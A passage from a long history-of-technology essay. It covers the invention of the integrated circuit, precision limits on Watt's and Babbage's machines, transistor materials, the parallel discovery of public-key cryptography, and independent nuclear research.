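Kilby joined Texas Instruments in May 1958 and had not earned any holiday by the summer, when about 90% of the staff took theirs together. He knew that the company could make semiconductors cheaply, so he looked for a way to make every part of a circuit from them. When his supervisor, Willis Adcock, returned and asked for proof that this would work, Kilby built a circuit from separate silicon parts and showed it to him on 28 August. Then he took germanium wafers that the company already made for transistors, with the diffused layers and metal contacts in place, and chose a circuit to suit them. Technicians cut the wafers into bars about 10 mm long and put black wax by hand on the areas they didn't want to etch. The first oscillator worked on 12 September, fifty days after Kilby recorded the idea in his notebook.

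Kilby had diffusion but not the planar process, and his first device was germanium, which doesn't form a stable protective oxide as silicon does. So he connected the parts with fine gold wires that arched through the air. Texas Instruments' first commercial version, the Type 502 of March 1960, was silicon but still used gold wires, with air gaps separating the parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*.

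Kilby had therefore eliminated the separate parts, but the connections were still made by hand. The Type 502 cost $450, and Texas Instruments shipped only a few dozen for evaluation before it adopted planar methods with deposited metal, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*. In his patent application, Kilby also suggested making the connections by covering the wafer with an insulator such as silicon oxide, except at the contacts, and laying gold on top. This method was close to Noyce's design and was the subject of the patent dispute.

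### The patent dispute

The patent office granted Noyce's patent in April 1961 and Kilby's in June 1964. Kilby had also filed a longer application in January 1962 that clearly described metal strips stuck to the oxide, and the office held an interference proceeding to decide who had invented them first. Its board gave Kilby four of the six disputed claims and Noyce two. Both men appealed.

Judge Almond's 1969 appeal court opinion in *Robert N. Noyce, Appellant, v. Jack St. Clair Kilby, Appellee* depended on whether "laid down" implied "adherent". Noyce's claims required a conductor "adherent" to the oxide, while Kilby's application of February 1959 said that material such as gold could be "laid down" on it. Kilby's lawyers cited a dictionary that applies "lay" to carpets and pavements, but experts for both sides agreed that something laid down need not stick. The court held that Kilby's text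 had to imply adhesion necessarily and that it did not, so Noyce won all the disputed claims.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Advanced information on the Nobel Prize in Physics 2000* (2000) attributes the court's decision to the choice of metal, since aluminium sticks to silicon oxide and gold does not stick well. The difference was important for manufacturing, but the court explicitly did not rely on the two sides' tests of gold. It decided whether one paragraph of Kilby's described one feature of Noyce's design, not who had invented the integrated circuit.

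When the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1970, the result mattered little commercially, because the companies had agreed in 1966 to share their licences, according to IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958*. The Computer History Museum's *1959* says the agreement included a net payment to Fairchild, while the Academy says Fairchild never received a royalty. Noyce said in 1975 that nobody could legally make an integrated circuit without licences from both companies.

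In 2000 Kilby received half of the Nobel Prize in Physics "for his part in the invention of the integrated circuit". Noyce was ineligible because he had died in 1990. Kilby told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that he had not expected the prize, because the circuit "didn't have much new physics in it".

### One invention or two?

George Steber, writing in the magazine *Nuts & Volts*, found that in the 1960s people credited Kilby, Lehovec, Noyce and Hoerni with the integrated circuit. In the 1970s they cut the list to Kilby and Noyce and then to Kilby alone, and since 2000 historians have lengthened it again. The lists differ partly because people define the invention differently. If it is any circuit in one piece of semiconductor, even Kilby had forerunners. In the mid to late 1950s engineers at RCA, Bell Labs and IBM put several components on one chip to make particular devices, such as counters,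 though none of their methods worked for circuits in general. If it is a circuit that a factory can make in large numbers, the credit belongs to Noyce and Hoerni.

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of the planar IC* says that Kilby and Noyce had the same idea but implemented it in entirely different ways. That seems right, but only Noyce's design solved the difficulty of joining thousands of parts cheaply and reliably. Kilby and Noyce are not a clear case of simultaneous invention by the strict test that Hall and Héroult pass, which requires two working versions based on the same principle.

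Kilby and Noyce seem to have thought of the integrated circuit independently. Noyce wrote his notebook entry on the idea before Texas Instruments announced Kilby's circuit in March 1959. In 1976 he said that people in the industry were already talking about putting several devices together. He allowed that some of the talk might have started with Texas Instruments, but did not think he would have recognised Kilby's name at the time.

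It is less clear that Fairchild would have acted so soon on its own. The historian Leslie Berlin, whose biography of Noyce is discussed in MIT Technology Review, found that Noyce at first did nothing with the idea in his notebook. Gordon Moore, another Fairchild founder, remembered Noyce presenting it to colleagues that spring, at a meeting they held because of rumours that Texas Instruments was about to show a circuit. Noyce thought this plausible but did not remember the rumours. He gave more credit to the company's patent attorney, John Ralls, who pressed the founders to think of other uses for the planar process. If Moore was right, the six months between the two patent applications were partly the time it took the news to reach California.

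### How much was left for Noyce to do?

Noyce played down his contribution, saying that a semiconductor physicist who worked on the problem would have found the same answer, and that if Fairchild had not invented the circuit, someone else soon would have. The planar transistor already had an insulating layer of oxide, and Moore had found that one metal could make contact with both types of silicon. While working on very small transistors, Fairchild had also seen that it could connect a tiny region by running metal through a hole to a larger pad on top of the oxide. Metal could cross the oxide to the next transistor in the same way.

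The dates partly support him. A colleague signed Hoerni's notebook page as read and understood on the day he wrote it, according to The Chip Letter's *The Invention of the Integrated Circuit*, yet Noyce's entry came almost fourteen months later. But nobody at Fairchild was developing the planar process for most of that time. Noyce had the wiring idea at about the time Hoerni went back to work on it, which suggests that the step was easy for someone who had the planar transistor in front of him, as hardly anyone outside Fairchild did.

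It was harder to decide that the circuit was worth making. Most engineers thought it wasteful to use expensive crystal for resistors and capacitors, which worked better in cheaper materials. Kilby recalled that fewer than 10% of the transistors made at the time worked properly. If faults had been random, a chip with four transistors would have worked one time in 10,000. In practice faults tended to cluster, because a badly processed slice spoiled everything on it, but it was still reasonable to worry about low yields. Noyce remembered getting about one working circuit for every two slices on Fairchild's more complicated early designs.

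The planar process looks like the bottleneck, and Hoerni is probably harder to replace than Kilby or Noyce, because no one else recorded inventing the process in a notebook within a few months of him. Another laboratory might well have made planar transistors within a few years, though, since Bell Labs had diffusion, oxide masking and photolithography before Fairchild existed, and its scientists were studying how oxide protects silicon.

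### Dummer's solid block

Dummer, who worked on the reliability of military electronics, told a symposium in Washington on 6 May 1952 that it now seemed possible to envisage "electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires". The block might have layers of insulating, conducting, rectifying and amplifying materials, which engineers would connect by cutting out areas of the layers. This fairly describes a chip, six years before Kilby's, but Dummer did not explain how to make one.

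In 1956 Geoffrey Dummer gave a British manufacturer a small contract to build an integrated circuit, but the attempt failed completely. Kilby thought this was partly because the firm used grown-junction transistors. Engineers made these by slowly pulling a crystal out of molten germanium and changing the impurities as it grew, which left a very thin layer buried inside that was hard to connect to.

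Dummer's contractor had a customer, a clear goal and four years' notice, but failed to produce a working circuit. Kilby went from much the same idea to a working circuit in fifty days, because he could start with diffused wafers from his company's production line. The comparison is imperfect because Bell Labs had diffused transistors by 1955, and a firm that used them might have got as far as Kilby did. It would still have needed wires to connect the components, because Hoerni had not yet thought of the planar process.

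Jacobi applied for his patent only about sixteen months after Bell Labs made the first transistor, so the idea of putting several transistors in one piece of material was easy to have almost as soon as transistors existed. No company seems to have produced his amplifier. There was also demand for smaller circuits. In the 1950s the American armed forces paid for several other ways of shrinking them, including standard-shaped parts that machines could stack and an Air Force project, "molecular engineering", to grow materials that did the work of a whole circuit. Fairchild's circuit came out of none of these projects, and Noyce said that it had no government money behind it, although military interest in small equipment was one of his reasons for wanting it.

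Early proposals may have helped by making engineers want a solid circuit. Noyce did not hear of Dummer's proposal until later, but he thought such ideas spread once someone has suggested them, much as everyone knew that hydrogen fusion would be nice to have. Dummer's laboratory held a conference on the subject in 1957, and Noyce thought Kilby had attended, though he wasn't sure.

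## When did precision, materials or instruments hold an invention back?

A single missing part, material or tool can hold up an invention, as the lack of suitable transistors helped to defeat Dummer's contractor. The last prerequisite to arrive, the pacing constraint, sets the invention's earliest possible date.

Most machines contain something that was new at the time, so a historian can nearly always claim afterwards that the lack of it had held the machine back. The claim is much stronger if people already had the idea, their attempts failed for a physical reason that somebody stated, and success came soon after that obstacle was removed. Several quick successes are better evidence than one. Lemley expects inventions to cluster when a limit on supply suddenly lifts, for example when batteries become much cheaper and last longer.

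The planar process meets these conditions fairly well. The heat-resisting steels in jet engines are a less clear case, because they improved gradually.

### Watt's leaking cylinder

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had pumped water out of British mines since 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next stroke's steam went into reheating it. In the spring of 1765 James Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He later wrote that the engine was complete in his mind within a day or two, and patented the condenser in 1769.

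Newcomen's engines could work with rough cylinders because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gaps. Watt couldn't use water, since it would have cooled the cylinder. He wrapped the piston in cork, oiled rags, old hats and paper, but it still leaked. He wrote that one 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider one way than the other at the worst place. If the cylinder was a regular oval, a round piston that just fitted inside it would have left gaps totalling 5.3 square inches, equal to a hole 2.6 inches across.

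Wonders of World Engineering describes Watt as delighted to get a cylinder that good, though some writers take his remark as a complaint. Either way, workshops could not make what he needed. John Smeaton, a leading engineer of the time, saw the engine and reported that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make it precisely enough.

Smeaton had built a boring mill for a Scottish ironworks in 1769. Its cutter was on the unsupported end of a long, thin bar, so it tended to follow whatever crooked hole the casting had left. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in north Wales, made cannon and had patented a way of boring them in 1774, according to History of Information. Around 1775 he built a mill for cylinders, with a thick, straight bar that ran through the cylinder and had a bearing at each end. The cutting head slid along the bar, so the bar determined the shape of the hole.

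Supporting a bar at both ends also makes it much stiffer. If the bar rests on two supports, a load in the middle bends it only one-sixteenth as far as the same load would bend the free end of an identical bar fixed at one end.

In 1776 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that Wilkinson had bored a 50-inch cylinder that "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". A shilling was probably about a twentieth of an inch thick, though some writers put it at a tenth. If it was a twentieth, the error had fallen from about 2% of the diameter to 0.1%, and packing could fill the remaining gaps. Boulton and Watt's first two commercial engines started work that year, one at a colliery near Tipton and the other at Wilkinson's ironworks.

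Watt's steam engine is one of the best examples of an invention held back by a lack of precision. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* describes Boulton and Watt's success as doubtful without Wilkinson's boring machine. According to Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills*, Watt could make no practical progress until Wilkinson could bore large cylinders accurately. That slightly overstates the case, because in late 1774, before Wilkinson had bored any cylinder for him, Watt told his father that his engine was running and worked much better than any other yet made.

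Watt had also been short of money. His first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773, and for several years Watt earned his living by surveying canals. To make a small engine work, he may have needed money and good workmen more than he needed Wilkinson, but he did need Wilkinson to make large engines that customers would pay for.

The boring mill Watt needed could also have been built earlier. Gunfounders had bored cannon for centuries. In 1734 the Coalbrookdale ironworks ordered a 12-foot wrought-iron bar for its boring mill, to be "as true as may be", and Grace's Guide takes this to mean that a cutting head already travelled along the bar. Coalbrookdale had everything it needed to make a stronger bar with a bearing at each end. If this is right, the tool could have existed about thirty years before Watt thought of the condenser, but few people had a reason to build it because Newcomen's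 engines ran well enough without it.

### Tools that made better tools

Wilkinson's mill made round holes, but workshops still made most other metal parts with hammers, chisels and files. By 1850 engineers had most of the basic machine tools that factories use today, and most of the change came between 1800 and 1840.

Accurate machines took so long to develop partly because they need accurate parts. A lathe cuts a screw by turning a metal cylinder while a tool moves along it at a steady rate. The best way to move the tool steadily is with another screw, called the lead screw, and any error in the lead screw is copied into the new one.

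Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* reproduces a 1916 account of how Maudslay, a London toolmaker, got round this. He mounted cylinders of wood, tin or brass so they could turn freely, and pressed a curved knife against them at a carefully measured angle. As a cylinder turned, the knife bit into it and drew it slowly forwards, while a second tool cut the thread. He chose the best of hundreds of these screws as lead screws for his first lathe, about 1797. By 1800 he had a lathe with 28 interchangeable gear wheels, so a single lead screw could produce threads of many different sizes.

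Most of the components of Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe were old. A French book of 1569 shows a lead screw, and a French encyclopaedia of 1772 shows a slide-rest, the sliding holder that keeps the tool steady. A patent of 1793 proposed linking the tool's movement to the turning of the work. Jesse Ramsden, an instrument maker, is said to have built a small lathe in 1775 that combined these parts as Maudslay's did. If so, a good screw-cutting lathe was possible more than twenty years before Maudslay's, but Ramsden's had little influence.

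Maudslay also made flat metal plates, which workmen used to check their work. He made them in threes and rubbed each against the other two. Two plates can fit together when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if they are flat, so the method doesn't need a flat surface to start with.

| Date | Maker | Work | Precision, in inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1770 | Watt's workmen | 18-inch cylinder | 0.375 |
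| 1776 | Wilkinson | 50-inch cylinder | About 0.05 |
| Before 1831 | Maudslay | Measuring instrument on his own bench | 0.001 |
| By 1833 | Joseph Clement, who had worked for Maudslay | Repeated parts for a calculating machine | 0.0015 to 0.002 |
| 1840s | Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay | Measuring machine | 0.000001 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because measuring a millionth of an inch is easier than making a part to that accuracy. According to IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, Whitworth showed engineers in 1859 that his machine could detect a one-inch iron bar lengthening at the touch of a finger. That is plausible, since warming such a bar by a tenth of a degree Celsius lengthens it by about a millionth of an inch. IMechE also reports that a sixteenth of an inch had counted as accurate before then, which may have been true of ordinary workshops,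 but Maudslay and Clement had been working to thousandths of an inch for years.

Leonardo da Vinci sketched several of these tools in the fifteenth century, though no workshop then could have made them well. But a few people made most of the progress, and several of them had worked in the same shop. Maudslay may therefore have been harder to replace than the age of his components suggests.

### Lilienfeld's transistor and the purity of germanium

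The transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in the 1920s needed better materials than were available at the time. He proposed passing a current along a thin film of semiconductor and controlling it with the voltage on a nearby metal plate. The plate would attract or repel charges in the film, changing how well the film conducted.

The plate can control the film only if the film doesn't contain too many charges. Certain impurities free electrons in germanium, which has about 4.4 × 10^22 atoms per cubic centimetre. The plate can repel only about 5 × 10^12 electrons from each square centimetre of film before the insulator between them breaks down. The table shows the results for a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, assuming each impurity atom frees one electron.

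| Impurity atoms | Free electrons per square centimetre of film | Share the plate can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4 × 10^14 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.4 × 10^12 | All, but only just |
| 1 in 300 million | 1.5 × 10^10 | All, easily |

A chemist of the 1920s would have considered a 99.99% pure material very pure, but that is only the table's first row. The last row is roughly the purity of the germanium that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain used to make the first transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. I worked out this figure from the germanium's electrical resistance, so it counts only the impurities that affect conduction.

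Much of the improvement came from radar. Ordinary valves worked badly at wavelengths of a few centimetres, so wartime receivers used a small crystal of silicon or germanium to detect the signal. Impure crystals were unreliable and burned out easily, so the American government paid laboratories, including Bell Labs and a group at Purdue University, to purify them. By about 1945 they had germanium good enough for a transistor, which was invented only two or three years later. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two Germans working in Paris, made a very similar device, apparently independently. Both had worked on crystal detectors for German radar during the war.

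The timing fits the idea that the transistor of 1947 had to wait for purer material, but that transistor was a different device from Lilienfeld's. The 1947 device had two gold contacts very close together on a piece of germanium. One contact injected positive charges, which changed the current through the other. Purity mattered because impurities and flaws in the crystal can trap the injected charges before they reach the second contact.

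William Shockley, also at Bell Labs, tried something close to Lilienfeld's design in 1945 with much purer material than Lilienfeld could have had, but the effect was far too weak. Bardeen suggested in 1946 that electrons stuck at the surface were shielding the inside of the material from the plate. Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng solved this at Bell Labs around 1960 with a transistor of Lilienfeld's general type, made from silicon covered with its own oxide. Lilienfeld's design therefore needed a well-behaved surface as well as a pure material, and the surface took longer to achieve.

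### Instruments and discoveries

Derek de Solla Price argued in *The science/technology relationship* (1984) that historians give theory too much credit for new science. He thought laboratory craft often comes first. Someone learns to make a better lens or vacuum pump and tries it out to see what it reveals, and theorists explain the results later. Watt's engine fits this pattern, because it went on sale almost fifty years before 1824, when Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work a heat engine can do.

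Sunspots are a good example of a discovery made with a new instrument. Hans Lippershey applied for his telescope patent in October 1608. By the end of 1611, Thomas Harriot in England, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany, and Galileo in Italy had all seen spots on the Sun through telescopes. Ogburn's list of multiples includes all four.

But the telescope was not strictly necessary for discovering sunspots. Chinese astronomers had recorded large ones with the naked eye for more than 1,600 years. In 1607 Johannes Kepler saw one in an image of the Sun that he had projected through a small hole, but he thought it was Mercury passing in front. Telescopes made discovery far more likely because they showed many more spots, which moved across the Sun from day to day and so were much harder to mistake for something else.

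Price's account fits less well when researchers know what they are looking for and build an instrument to find it. In the late 1920s physicists wanted to break up atomic nuclei by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, and according to the older physics it would take millions of volts to force one in, more than any machine could produce. In 1928 George Gamow showed that quantum mechanics lets a particle sometimes pass through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb over. John Cockcroft, at Cambridge, used Gamow's result to calculate that 300,000 volts would be enough for light nuclei.

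In April 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a machine that could reach several hundred thousand volts. They had found nothing with an earlier version, which reached about 280,000 volts in 1930, probably because they were looking for the wrong kind of radiation. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had a machine with enough energy by early 1932 but had not set it up to detect the fragments, and they confirmed the result within months. Theory had made the instrument possible years sooner than it would otherwise have been, and part of the remaining delay came from not knowing what to look for.

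### Babbage's Difference Engine

Charles Babbage's calculating machines are probably the best-known example of inventions designed before engineers could build them. Books of mathematical tables were full of mistakes, and in 1821 Babbage, an English mathematician, decided to make a machine that would calculate and print the tables. His Difference Engine worked by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which always differ by 2, so a machine can produce every square by adding. The British government paid for the work, and the toolmaker Joseph Clement made the parts. The project stopped in 1833 with about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts finished.

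The usual explanation for Babbage's failure to complete his calculating engines is that Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough. Doron Swade, who was curator of computing at the Science Museum in London, points out in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that no evidence from the time supports this. The museum decided to test the explanation by building a later design, Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage drew between 1847 and 1849.

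His team measured surviving parts from the first engine and found that Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. They made the new parts on modern machines, but no more accurately than Clement could have. The calculating section, with 4,000 parts, completed its first full calculation in November 1991. The printer, with another 4,000, followed in 2002. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that achievable precision "was not a limiting consideration".

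Swade blames people and money for the failure of Babbage's Difference Engine. Clement stopped work in a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop. Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, adds that the government had set no budget, ceiling or delivery date. According to the Science Museum's *The pride and passion of Mr Babbage*, Babbage's published attack on the scientific establishment in 1830 alienated the Royal Society, which had helped persuade the government to fund the machine. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, told ministers the machine was worthless, and they gave up on it in 1842.

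Demand was weak too. Swade notes in *Automatic Computation* that experts in England, Sweden and France all denied that the engines would be useful for making tables. He thinks Babbage cared more about the new mathematics the engines might make possible, while a popular lecturer, Dionysius Lardner, presented them mainly as a cure for printing errors.

The reconstruction is strong evidence that Clement could have made any single part, but weaker evidence that he could have made all of them at a reasonable price. The first engine had cost £17,470 by 1834, when a steam locomotive cost £784, and at Clement's pace the remaining 13,000 parts would have taken about another decade. The museum's contractors made 4,000 parts in six months. Collier and MacLachlan, in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, also think that the principles were sound but that the time and cost were too great. The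 time and money needed to make precise parts may therefore have held the engine back, even though the necessary accuracy was achievable.

A smaller, less sophisticated difference engine than Babbage's was possible. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a father and son in Sweden who had read about Babbage's work, finished a working one in 1843. It had a wooden frame, and they made it with hand tools and a primitive lathe.

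### Design, or trial and error?

A design can sometimes remove the need for a part that is hard to make. In the 1780s Watt wanted the piston to push the engine's beam as well as pull it, so he needed a rigid rod that moved in a straight line. Later engineers ran the rod between flat metal guides, but machines that could cut such guides cheaply were still about thirty years away. Watt instead used bars joined by pivots, which workshops could already make, to keep the end of the rod moving in a nearly straight line.

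Babbage did something similar in his engine, where metal wedges slid between the teeth of the number wheels and pushed any wheel that was slightly out of place back into position. This kept small errors in the parts from building up during a calculation. If a wheel was more than about two degrees out, the wedge hit a tooth and jammed the machine before it could give a wrong answer.

Other problems took repeated trials to solve. In 1796 Boulton and Watt tried out a large boring mill at their works in Birmingham. Wilkinson's principle was twenty years old by then, and they had some of the best engineers in Britain, but the mill vibrated. According to Grace's Guide, they replaced some gears with a worm drive, then others with belts, and then ordered a larger bar. The mill went into service in October 1799, almost three years after the first trial, and took 27.5 days to bore its first cylinder.

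The museum's engineers found some mistakes in Babbage's drawings by studying them. For example, the mechanism that carries tens from one wheel to the next could not work as drawn, and Allan Bromley, an Australian computer scientist, corrected it by mirroring some of the parts. They found other mistakes only by building the machine, which jammed for months in 1991. Swade recalls that even parts made by computer-controlled machines needed adjusting by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch.

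Outside engineers thought that friction would make the drive's handle impossible to turn, so the team added a gear that made it four times easier. Friction turned out not to be the problem, but one of the cams that moved the wedges was too steep, which nobody had predicted. Without the extra gear, nobody could have turned the handle past that cam.

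## Do isolated groups arrive at the same inventions?

Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that nobody can rerun history to see whether the same inventions appear. Groups that work without news of each other are the closest substitute. In open science, rivals usually stop when they hear of a first success, but a group that hasn't heard keeps working. If it succeeds, historians can count a repeat they would otherwise have missed, and if it is still stuck twenty years later, that is evidence that the invention was not inevitable.

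Isolation is rarely complete, and even groups that never communicate may have learned from the same textbooks. An isolated group also has fewer people than the whole world, so it will tend to take longer to solve each problem.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. A network of 1,000 people needs about half a million keys if every pair has its own, and armed forces struggled to distribute so many. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret first. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key private to decode it.

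James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that in the 1960s everyone there, including him, thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret, so nobody looked for a way round it. Then he read a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secret telephone calls. It proposed that the listener add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end, which required no shared secret. Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with written codes, and in bed one night he proved in a few minutes that it was possible in theory. He wrote up the proof in January 1970 but didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method.

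Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found one almost four years later. In his method, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover the message, but finding them from *N* alone takes far too long. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method now called RSA. It works the same way but allows powers other than *N*, so Cocks's method is a special case.

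Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different kind of method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a version that took several messages back and forth, which he later simplified. In the simpler version, two people openly agree on a base *x* and a modulus *q*, the number they will divide by. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *x*^*a*, and the other chooses *b* and sends the remainder of *x*^*b*. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, and both get the remainder of *x*^(*ab*), which they can use as a key. With a base of 3, a modulus of 17 and secret numbers of 5 and 7, they send each other 5 and 11, and both end up with 10. An eavesdropper would have to work back from the remainders to the secret powers, which is easy here but infeasible when *q* has 300 digits.

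In America, two people came to the idea by separate routes. Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed it for a course project in the autumn of 1974. He suggested sending a million puzzles, each hiding a key. The recipient solves any one of them in about a minute, while an eavesdropper has to solve half a million on average to find the same one, which would take about a year. According to Merkle's account in *Public-Key Cryptography*, his lecturer rejected the proposal, and a journal's reviewer called the paper "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The journal took almost three years to print it.

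Whitfield Diffie, at Stanford, began with a different problem, how to sign an electronic message so that nobody can forge the signature. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) dates his solution to May 1975 and says he soon saw it would also let strangers exchange secret messages. He and Merkle learned of each other only after Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman circulated a paper that December.

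| Step | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is needed | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | Almost 5 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange by raising to powers | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | Uncertain |
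| A method based on the knapsack problem | Nobody | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

The first two gaps are good evidence of independent invention, because GCHQ's notes are dated and the Americans did not know about them. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the American National Security Agency, says Diffie and Hellman were unaware of the work. GCHQ disclosed it only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention.

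The third step is less certain, because GCHQ kept its own work secret but its staff could read what the Americans published. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which contains the key exchange, reached the journal on 3 June 1976, and Diffie and Hellman presented the method at a conference that month. Williamson set out the same method on 10 August in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976). Ellis insists that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, which is plausible because the 1974 note already relied on similar mathematics.

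GCHQ also found the method based on primes before the key exchange, while the Americans found the key exchange first. Only the Americans based a method on the knapsack problem, which is to work out which items from a collection add up exactly to a given total, and that method turned out to be insecure. Digital signatures, which were Diffie's starting point, play no part in Ellis's account.

GCHQ and the Americans also used their results very differently. In his 1976 note, Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was secure. He estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on a key. The American work became the basis of secure connections on the internet. If the Americans had not made the same discovery, GCHQ's would have stayed secret and could not have helped others, just as secret radar work in one country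 could not help another.

### One formula, six teams

Several countries began to study nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and soon stopped publishing what they found. A reactor needs to know whether one splitting uranium atom leads to at least one more. When an atom splits it releases neutrons, some of which are lost and some of which split other atoms. The four-factor formula works out the balance by multiplying four quantities:

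*k* = *η* × *f* × *p* × *ε*

Here *η* is the number of new neutrons for each one the fuel absorbs, *f* is the share of absorbed slow neutrons that go to the fuel, *p* is the share of neutrons that escape capture while slowing down, and *ε* accounts for the few extra neutrons released when fast neutrons split atoms. If *k* is above 1 in a reactor so big that hardly any neutrons leak out, the reaction can sustain itself.

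In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, the historian Spencer Weart found that physicists discovered the formula independently at least six times, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. According to *Convergence*, three of the six teams were American, and a Japanese team came close. Kelly calls the formula one for making a bomb, but Weart describes it as an elementary part of reactor theory.

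Most of the teams ignored the formula. Only the French and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which ran the first reactor in December 1942, combined it with experiments, and the two teams did so in entirely different ways. Weart wrote that "we need not conclude that the physics developed inevitably in a unique pattern".

Kelly thinks the formula was inevitable in its abstract form, though not in the notation and assumptions each team chose. He is probably right about the abstract form, since anyone who follows a neutron through a reactor has to account for much the same losses. But the six teams are weaker evidence than they look, because they weren't isolated for long. Physicists everywhere had read about the discovery of fission in early 1939. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, one group tried to restrict news of chain reactions that spring, but censorship wasn't fairly complete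 until more than a year later. The teams therefore started with the same recent facts and very similar training.

Groups using the same formula could also make different decisions. In 1941 German physicists measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a figure that was too high, probably because of impurities. They chose heavy water, which was scarce, instead of graphite. Fermi's team used very pure graphite.

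### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, is a longer test of the same kind. Five states are known to have developed full-scale versions, all in secret.

| State | First atomic test | First full-scale hydrogen test | Time between | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | British scientists took part in the wartime project |
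| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | Spies had passed on early American ideas |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | Worked with the Americans until 1946 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Soviet help with the atomic bomb until about 1960 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | Reportedly a British hint in 1967 |

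The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme is the closest to an independent second invention. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, had passed on American ideas from the 1940s, but those ideas did not work, and both countries spent years on similar dead ends. In early 1951 the Americans found the approach that succeeded. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a weapon of their own design that got part of its energy from fusion but could not be made much more powerful. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues found their successful approach in early 1954. Historians still argue about whether the Soviets learned anything from the fallout of the 1952 American test. Soviet scientists who took part said they had not managed to analyse it.

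From November 1952 everyone knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Knowing that something can be made helps others make it, as seeing samples of vulcanised rubber helped Hancock. The three later programmes are therefore poor evidence that the invention would have come without the Americans. British scientists also studied fallout from foreign tests, and French weapons scientists have written that a British official told them which of their existing ideas was right.

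Even with that knowledge, France took three times as long as China to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. So when a country succeeded depended heavily on how many good people it assigned to the problem and how urgently its leaders wanted the result.

### Science divided by war

Governments chose the problems for secret projects, so ordinary science is a better test of whether isolated people choose the same problems. The First World War split scientists into two camps, and Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the effect in 2018. Clancy reports that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that conferences with speakers from both sides mostly stopped. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

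They also compared what scientists worked on by translating the titles of papers into English, reducing the words to their roots, and using a statistical method to judge which titles were about similar topics. They compared each paper with the five most similar titles from its own country, from its allies and from the enemy. Before 1914, for example, an American paper was about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. The similarity to enemy papers then fell every year until the war ended. After the war it stopped falling but did not fully recover.

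This is fairly strong evidence that contact keeps scientists working on the same subjects. It doesn't show that each side would have failed to find the other's results, because the two sides had stopped working on the same questions. The war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, which may explain part of the change in subjects, and four years is too short to see what each side would eventually have found.

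### Soviet and American mathematics

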